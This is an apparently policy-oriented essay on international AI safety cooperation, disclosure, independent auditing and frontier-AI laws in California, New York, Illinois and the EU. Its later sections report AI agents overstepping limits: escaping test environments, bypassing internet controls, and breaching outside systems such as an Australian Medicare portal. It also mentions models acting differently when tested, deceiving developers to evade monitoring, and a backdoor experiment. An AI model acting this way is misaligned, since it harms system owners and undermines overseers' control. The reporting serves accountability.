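Mengesha thinks the registry could start with a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them and regular exercises. Access to sensitive plans would need to be restricted. A single country, a pair of allies or one industry could begin, if their procedures were compatible enough to be joined with others later.

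The registry would solve only part of the problem in the example, because the players would learn what others will do but not where the threshold is. Mengesha also accepts that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that regulated companies might influence which scenarios count. The paper doesn't include a trial of the idea. The Hugging Face breach shows that an accident at one company can quickly become another company's problem. But the UN panel's immediate lesson from the breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which a registry of crisis plans wouldn't have fixed.

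### Two precedents

Countries have cooperated successfully both to stop doing something harmful, under the Montreal Protocol, and to share the cost of research, at CERN.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The United States had good reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that cutting American CFCs would bring the country more than $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. But the ozone layer would still have been damaged if other countries had kept increasing production, so the treaty gave them reasons to join.

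One reason was that members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stop selling to them, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Suppose joining costs a country 10, and staying out costs it 0.2 in lost trade for each member. Staying out then costs 4 when there are 20 members and 12 when there are 60, at which point every remaining country does better by joining.

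The treaty also made joining easier for poorer countries. They had ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer countries helped pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Every member of the UN eventually ratified the treaty.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be to sell advanced chips and cloud computing only to countries that accept a limit on dangerous development. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so it would be possible to exclude countries that refuse. The same money could help poorer countries test the models they use.

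But the Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes, whereas a developer that withholds its strongest model may have nothing as profitable to sell. The United States has also used export controls on chips to slow China's AI industry, so China could easily see a new restriction as a weapon. It would then have even more reason to make its own chips, and the threat of exclusion would lose its force.

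#### CERN

Twelve European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954. Members pay each year roughly in proportion to national income. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the lab to make its results public. A country that stays out doesn't harm the others, so CERN doesn't need trade penalties against non-members.

A similar laboratory for AI safety would suit research that no company wants to fund, such as mathematical guarantees. The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund with Canadian and Australian partners, already pools money on a small scale.

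Sharing the cost matters less for AI safety than it did for particle physics, because the United States could justify paying for a large safety laboratory by itself. A joint laboratory would be more useful for building trust, because American and Chinese officials would both have more reason to believe a warning if their own scientists had worked on the result.

Unlike CERN, an AI safety laboratory would need to study models that private developers guard closely. If it trained its own frontier models instead, it could become another competitor. Requiring it to publish everything could also spread findings that make models more capable. A CERN for AI safety therefore makes most sense for theory and for testing methods that are safe to publish.

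### What rivals can share

A government may refuse to share safety research because it could help a rival build stronger AI. Mengesha expects rivalry to make states hide their capabilities and weaknesses, and thinks uniform global standards with binding enforcement are unrealistic for now. Making a rival's AI safer could also encourage the rival to move faster. In Gan's model, racing developers responded to a safety requirement by putting more of their compute into capability research.

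*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that some safety knowledge offers little competitive advantage. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Its examples of such knowledge in AI include thresholds for unacceptable risk and some methods of verification.

A country can decide whether to share a safety method by comparing the protection it gains with the advantage it gives up. Suppose sharing would cut the chance of a serious accident in a rival's laboratory from 2% to 1%, and the accident would do the sharing country 1,000 units of harm. Sharing reduces that country's expected harm by 10 units, so it should share the method if the advantage it gives up is worth 3 units, but not if it is worth 15.

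Countries can also share part of what they know. AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data about biological weapons. Likewise, the United States could tell China that an agent had escaped and what it was attacking without explaining how the agent worked.

### Fairness to poorer countries

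Most countries have no frontier developer and little influence over the rules. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that the UN's advisory body found that 118 of 193 member states had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

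Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to growth, as many did with limits on carbon emissions. Critics of climate agreements have also argued that powerful states use apparently neutral rules to keep control over poorer ones. Promising that safe AI will eventually make everyone rich doesn't resolve these concerns, because a poor country could miss out on benefits now and still have no say later.

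A limit on frontier development would do little direct harm to most of these countries, since they have no developer near the frontier. They would gain protection from disasters they can't prevent themselves. But they would have to wait longer for better models, and if a country later wanted to build its own, the limit might protect the countries already ahead.

Giving poorer countries ten extra years to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did, would be a poor solution for AI. A small country's CFCs added only a little to the damage, whereas one dangerous model developed in any country could cause a catastrophe. Richer countries should therefore compensate poorer ones rather than exempt them. If a limit costs a country $50 million a year in delayed services, the others could pay it that amount each year or provide access to existing models worth as much. Compensation wouldn't give the country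 a say in where the limit is set, so it would also need a vote.

### Small groups or everyone?

Broad agreements are slow because every new member brings another set of demands. Suppose an agreement needs every country to accept it, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. Two countries will both accept it about 90% of the time. The chance that all 193 UN members will accept it is about 1 in 20,000.

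Some people therefore favour small groups of capable states. The case for small groups is strongest when the goal is to limit dangerous development, because only a few countries have developers that could break the limit, and most of those developers are in the United States and China. Starting with a small group also worked for aviation and nuclear safety.

A small group can still leave dangerous gaps. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. Frontier developers need huge data centres and enough power to run them, so moving is slow, but a ten-year limit would give them plenty of time to do it. Countries outside the group may also catch up, and they'll have little loyalty to rules they didn't help write.

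The United States and China could agree on a limit first, then use access to chips and financial help to bring in other countries before those countries have developers able to break it. Scientific evidence and incident reports can be open to every country from the start, because a government that ignores a warning doesn't prevent others from using it.

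## What must outsiders be able to see, and why?

An agreement to share the cost of AI safety or limit dangerous development can last only if the parties can tell who is keeping it. Transparency lets them see this. It also lets people reuse safety findings, and lets governments, customers and voters correct developers that fall short.

Outsiders need different information for different purposes. A developer deciding whether to stick to an agreement only needs to know that its competitors have done their share. An engineer who wants to copy a safety method needs the method itself. A regulator needs evidence of what a developer did wrong and the power to act on it.

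### A pledge that nobody can check

Take the ten developers again, with a programme that costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of them. Suppose each agrees to do a tenth of the work in its own laboratory, where the others can't see it. Each tenth costs 3 and is worth 1 to every developer. A developer that secretly does nothing saves 3 and loses 1, so it comes out 9 ahead instead of 7. If all ten do nothing, none of them gains anything.

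An assurance contract wouldn't prevent this, because a developer can sign it and then not do the work. Suppose the others would respond to cheating by stopping the programme for a year, and the cheat would lose 7 as a result. Cheating gains only 2, so the others can deter it without seeing everything, as long as they have more than a 29% chance (2/7) of finding out.

They do need to avoid false alarms. If each honest developer has a 10% chance of looking like a cheat in any year, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will. The programme would often stop even though everyone had kept their promise.

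OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of its compute on aligning superintelligent AI was very hard to check. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six sources who said that the team responsible never got close to that share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. A New Yorker investigation put the share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has said it is upholding the commitment.

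One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The pledge was also a share of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of that amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later, and 5% would be about 0.6%. A pledge that outsiders could check would give an amount for each year, define what counts as safety work and name somebody to measure it.

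### What developers could disclose

| Disclosure | What it can show | What it can't show | How a developer could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money and compute spent on safety | Effort | Whether the work reduced any risk | Label capability research as safety |
| Safety framework | What the developer has promised | Whether it keeps the promise | Set limits too high or too vague to matter |
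| Test results | Failures that testers found | That there are no others | Publish only the flattering results |
| Incidents | Failures that happened in practice | How many went unnoticed | Look less hard |
| Access for outside researchers | Problems the developer missed or left out | Problems in whatever they can't examine | Give them too little time, or a safer version |

#### Spending

A developer can spend a lot on safety research that fails, or find a serious flaw cheaply, so spending measures effort rather than safety. Spending figures are still useful for checking whether a developer has paid its share.

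Outsiders can check some of this without relying on the developer. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell whether the training is for safety or capability.

Some developers describe their safety spending without giving amounts. For example, Amazon's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lists university research awards and a company laboratory as investments in safety, but not how much they cost.

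*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including how they divide compute between teams. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Wan and colleagues changed the questions and the list of companies between the two years, so the fall may overstate or understate the real change. A clearer sign of decline is that AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

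The index measures openness rather than safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than those of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which all scored near the middle.

#### Frameworks and test results

A safety framework helps outsiders only if they can tell when the developer has broken it. They can check a promise not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a given set of dangerous tasks, but a promise to take risks seriously is too vague to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that frameworks often set very high limits for unacceptable risk and are vague about how well the safeguards work. They therefore want auditors to judge developers against the industry's best practice as well as their own promises.

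Good test results are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. Even if those requests are typical of real use, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300,000 failures in 100 million such requests. A determined attacker will also try things that no tester thought of, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

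Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

#### Incidents

A count of incidents can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. If two developers each have 100 incidents, and one notices 80 while the other notices 10, the careful one will appear eight times as dangerous. Brundage and colleagues warn that bad publicity could encourage developers to hide what they find. Regulators could reduce this problem by penalising late or missing reports much more heavily than the incidents themselves, and by asking how each developer looks for incidents.

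#### Access

Outside researchers can find problems that a developer did not want to find. But Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside researchers could only send a model questions and read its answers. They seldom had more than a few weeks, and sometimes the developer changed the model before they finished.

More thorough testing requires a version of the model without its safeguards, because otherwise testers can't tell whether the model is unable to help with a weapon or is refusing to. It may also require training records and interviews with staff. Researchers who test how well a company catches misuse may have to break its terms of service, so they need the company to promise not to sue them for honest research.

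### Who should see what

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government about safety tests, but not the public. Deepak P. argues that this isn't enough to deal with hidden harms such as discrimination. He lists three other things a developer could make visible: the code and training data, the goals built into the system, and the reasons for each decision. A job applicant rejected by an AI system would learn much more from the reasons than from the developer's safety budget.

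Some information is too dangerous to publish. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The developer needs the exact phrase to fix the flaw, and other developers need it to check their own models. The public needs to know that the flaw existed and how long the developer took to fix it. An auditor bound by confidentiality can confirm both without revealing the phrase.

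An auditor can also check what a company has blacked out. Brundage and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has read the full version of a developer's safety document and then commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Confidential disclosure works well for assuring competitors that each is doing its share, because they need only a trustworthy yes or no. It also works for correcting problems if a regulator sees the evidence and can act on it. It does very little to help others reuse a method, because a method that only an auditor has read remains a club good, which outsiders can't use.

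### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can reveal trade secrets and make theft easier. If each person with access to a model's weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, giving 20 auditors access adds about two percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak. But most audits don't need the weights, and companies already manage similar risks when they let potential buyers inspect their accounts. AI companies can have auditors work on company premises or divide the sensitive material among several auditors.

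Evaluators also limit access among their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Software that lets an outsider test a model while both sides keep their secrets is less developed. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

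Secrecy is sometimes justified, but Brundage and colleagues think that much of what is missing from public reports can't be explained by good reasons for secrecy.

Compliance costs burden small companies most. An audit that costs $5 million would equal about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but 25% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Rules that apply only to companies with the most capable models would avoid most of this burden. Voluntary audits would recreate the free-rider problem, because careful companies would pay for them and their competitors wouldn't.

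### What makes an auditor independent

#### Who chooses and pays

Financial auditing has dealt with the same problem for more than a century. A company's accounts contain secrets, so an outside accountant examines them in private and publishes an opinion that investors can use. But the company usually chooses and pays the accountant.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit could therefore have cost Andersen both fees, and Andersen was sometimes checking arrangements it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors still depend on their clients, and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

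Good experimental evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Audits often cost less than it would have cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

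The experiment covered 473 factories. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring better people.

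Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy than repeat measurements. A second agency can check a pollution reading by putting another probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is.

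A rule against relying on one client would also be hard to copy from other industries. They often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its fees from its largest client. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking into payment by insurers, from a pool run by a regulator, or through a levy on the industry, but don't recommend any of them yet.

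#### What the auditor may see and say

Even an unpaid auditor can still depend on a company that controls what the auditor sees. The Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, is an extreme case. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers.

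Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or promote auditing, so they stand to gain if auditing grows, but the paper's examples from other industries still support its argument.

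Auditors need the right to publish their findings because a company can otherwise suppress an unfavorable report. An auditor should let the company correct errors and remove dangerous details, but shouldn't need the company's permission to publish the conclusion. Conclusions also need an expiry date, since the company may change its model a week later.

### Evaluators with ties to AI companies

No auditor of frontier developers yet has all of these protections. METR has some of them:

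| | Arthur Andersen at Enron | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | A random draw | The evaluator and the company agree |
| Who pays? | The company | A central pool | Donors, with some public money |
| Can the company refuse an audit? | No | No | Yes |
| Who checks the auditor? | Mainly other accountants | A second agency, without warning | No official body |

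METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to those developers' models. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, adds that several developers provide this access for research even when METR isn't evaluating them. If a developer withdrew the access, METR's research would suffer, so the developer has some influence over METR without paying it.

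Access has improved since early 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and reviewed non-public evidence. It gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. This protects legitimate secrets, but it could let a company remove the evidence behind an unwelcome finding. METR could guard against that by stating how much evidence each company held back and whether that evidence would have changed the conclusions.

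Donors can themselves have ties to AI companies. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and Jaan Tallinn, long the fund's main donor, led an early funding round for Anthropic. The link is indirect, and because METR has many other supporters, no single donor is likely to have much control over it.

Epoch AI depends much more on one funder. It develops tests that companies use to compare their models, though it isn't an auditor. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or about 96% of the donations with stated amounts in Epoch AI's *Support us*. One of Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. Epoch AI has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests some of its funds in AI and chip companies.

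Epoch AI publishes all of this and, before accepting a project, considers whether it will have full editorial independence. Some evaluators also publish their rules on conflicts of interest, as Apollo Research does in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Disclosure lets readers account for possible bias but doesn't remove it.

The bias could run in either direction. A donor who owns AI shares might prefer reassuring reports, while one who fears a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. Having several funders with different interests would also help, as would publishing enough detail for a sceptic to repeat the tests.

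### Small public copies of large models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that every developer that releases a frontier model also publish a much smaller version within one to three months. The developer would train this "analog" on the same data and then use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, or 5 billion to 50 billion for a model with a trillion. Anyone could download and modify it, so outsiders could study it without asking permission.

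The proposal is mainly that researchers could look for flaws in the analog and work out fixes that the developer could apply to the full-sized model.

The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that disabled the backdoor. They translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it reduced the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another team transferred vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had much the same effects as vectors made for that model.

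These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in model size was eightfold, and a fix found on an analog would have to work on a model 20 to 200 times larger. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave in ways that small ones don't, and that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage. The researchers all work at the AI company Martian, and one also worked on the backdoor experiment.

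Upadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that distillation can shrink a model with very little loss of ability, which is in tension with their argument that analogs would be too weak to help criminals or take customers from the original. An analog closer to the original is more useful to safety researchers but also more dangerous to publish, and developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The proposal would require a security check before publication and a delay of up to three months.

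The estimated cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters is $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, which looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues note that cost should rise in proportion to size when the data is the same, which would put an analog at 0.5% to 5% of the original's training cost. For a $100 million model, that is $500,000 to $5 million, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

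An analog would do much less to prove that a developer is keeping its promises. Outsiders couldn't use the analog to tell how much the developer spent on safety or whether the developer had applied their fixes to the full-sized model. A developer could also train the analog more carefully than the product it sells. Auditors would therefore still have to examine the full-sized model.

Upadhyay and colleagues suggest making the scheme voluntary for the first year. Developers could use that year to try outsiders' fixes on their largest models and publish how many worked and how many failed.

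## Do present laws and pledges make safety work visible?

Present laws and pledges make safety work only partly visible. The European Union and California make large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York will follow in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. Much of the useful detail goes to regulators rather than the public, and none of the rules reveals how much a developer spends on safety.

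### The rules side by side

In September 2025 California passed the first state law in America aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315 that summer. In Europe, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

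The state columns in this table are based on the text of the laws: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The last column combines the AI Act with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

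| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same | Any provider of such a model |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of the training data |
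| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Independent checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation of models, under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
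| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration and incidents, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A smaller company that trains a model above the states' threshold still has to report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. But the main penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that didn't comply would risk very little.

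A threshold based on compute is easy to apply but goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could be matched with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ in 2027, and the state laws would not cover the later model, although it would be just as dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

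The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. The rejected job applicant in Deepak P.'s example would therefore learn nothing from any of the reports.

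### Developers write their own rules

Each state requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. Developers used to make such promises voluntarily, but now the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework.

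However, the states don't set a minimum standard for the promise. A state can fine a developer for exceeding a precise limit, but a developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards faces much less risk of a fine. The law may therefore encourage developers to promise less.

Developers can also change their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. All three state laws would require a company making such a change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would learn about the change and could criticise the reasons, but the state couldn't reject the change.

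The laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it, but they are confidential.

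Employees may be the best source of information about a company that ignores its own warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California and Illinois protect employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger. New York's law has no such protection (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

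Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment with them and called the law "foundational but limited". Supporters see starting with disclosure as an advantage. Brookings describes California's approach as building the evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology that could bring large benefits. That makes sense if the disclosures are good enough to show what later regulation should require, but nobody can tell yet because companies have been reporting for less than a year.

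### What the Illinois audits will add

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on frameworks and transparency.

The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor. The same arrangement produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat.

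The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from both the published copy and the one it gives the state.

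This audit would show whether the company is doing what it promised, but it would be much less useful for judging whether the promise was good enough. Suppose a framework requires one week of testing for biological risks, and the company does exactly that. The auditor should report that the company complied, even if a competent team would need two months to find the danger.

The audits will also start late. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, AI may fully automate software engineering before anyone reads the first audit report.

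### Europe tells regulators more than the public

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but according to SAIG, a provider that doesn't sign has to show that its own approach is equally adequate.

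Signatories to the Code of Practice have to give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report should cover the risks, the steps taken against them and the results of external evaluations, and the developer has to update it as risks change. The regulator can therefore see the developer's reasoning before the public starts using the model. An outside researcher who wants to reuse a safety method gets much less information, because the report goes to the AI Office.

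AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the code also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. These evaluators may find a danger that the framework doesn't mention and that an Illinois audit could miss, while an Illinois auditor is more likely to notice that a company has stopped following its own procedures. A developer that operates in both places will face both kinds of check, and outsiders would learn more if they could compare the results.

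### How much the penalties matter

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate, about eight minutes of revenue would cover the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois or New York, and about 24 minutes would cover the maximum for a later one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Covering those would have taken about 80 minutes and four hours of revenue, respectively.

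Three per cent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion. Suppose that obeying the rules would delay a model and cost its developer $500 million. A fine of $1 million wouldn't persuade the developer to obey, even if it were certain to be imposed, but a fine of $2 billion would if the developer thought it had more than a 25% chance of having to pay.

The state penalties apply to each violation, so several violations would cost more. A company might care more about bad publicity than the fine, especially if it sells to banks and governments or has just listed its shares. But bad publicity also punishes companies that break voluntary promises, so it can't be the main reason for having a law.

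### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. PPC Land reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, because it is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

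Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. The developer monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
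4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The third layer goes further than the Illinois law by having the auditor assess whether the safeguards work. But the accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. None of its four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.

#### The case for it

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised what he called "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety is how companies earn trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident AI works as intended.

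The accord also has practical advantages. Six competitors agreed to the same four steps on the same day, whereas the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which auditors need to produce comparable results. According to the accord, governments might later turn its measures into law, which would be easier if companies had already tried them.

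#### The case against it

Safety advocates object that the voluntary AI safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't enforceable. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord sets out no consequences for companies that ignore it. Even Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

The companies may also have promised very little that was new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they already followed several of the recommended practices, and that these don't always work. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

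The lack of publicity is probably the most serious weakness. In the ten-developer example, the others could deter a developer from cheating if they had more than a 29% chance of finding out. Their chance may be much lower if each auditor reports only to the board of the company it audits. Publishing the auditor's conclusion, without the sensitive details, would help a great deal and cost almost nothing.

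Even perfect audits wouldn't remove the pressure to move quickly. Gan finds that racing developers respond to safety requirements by speeding up. No Chinese developer signed either, so an American company could still argue that it has to keep up with rivals that made no such promises.

### What happened when things went wrong

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

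A delay of at least two months looks like a good argument for New York's 72-hour deadline. But that deadline probably wouldn't have helped, because the state laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which has to fit one of four descriptions:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk happens and causes harm.
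- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A breach with minor effects doesn't fit the first three. It would fit the fourth only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI and its behaviour pointed to a much larger danger. California's law was already in force in June, but a company could reasonably have concluded it had nothing to report.

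Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the federal government and to state agencies but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's law more broadly lets the state's new AI office share reports with "other governmental entities". This kind of event better fits the EU code's separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline. But that report would go to European officials, who have no duty to Australian patients.

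A better rule would require a developer to notify the owner whenever its AI agent enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The owner could then fix the security flaw and check what the agent had taken. Nobody would have to decide whether the incident was a warning of catastrophe, which is the hardest part of applying the present definition.

#### Incidents that companies chose to publish

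Companies have disclosed more than the state laws seem to require. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

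These reports are useful because they name the company and describe what happened. Reports to the states are exempt from public-records laws, so the public will learn much less from them. California will publish a yearly summary from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029, but the summaries will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. Customers and competitors couldn't use them to tell which developers are safer and which are careless.

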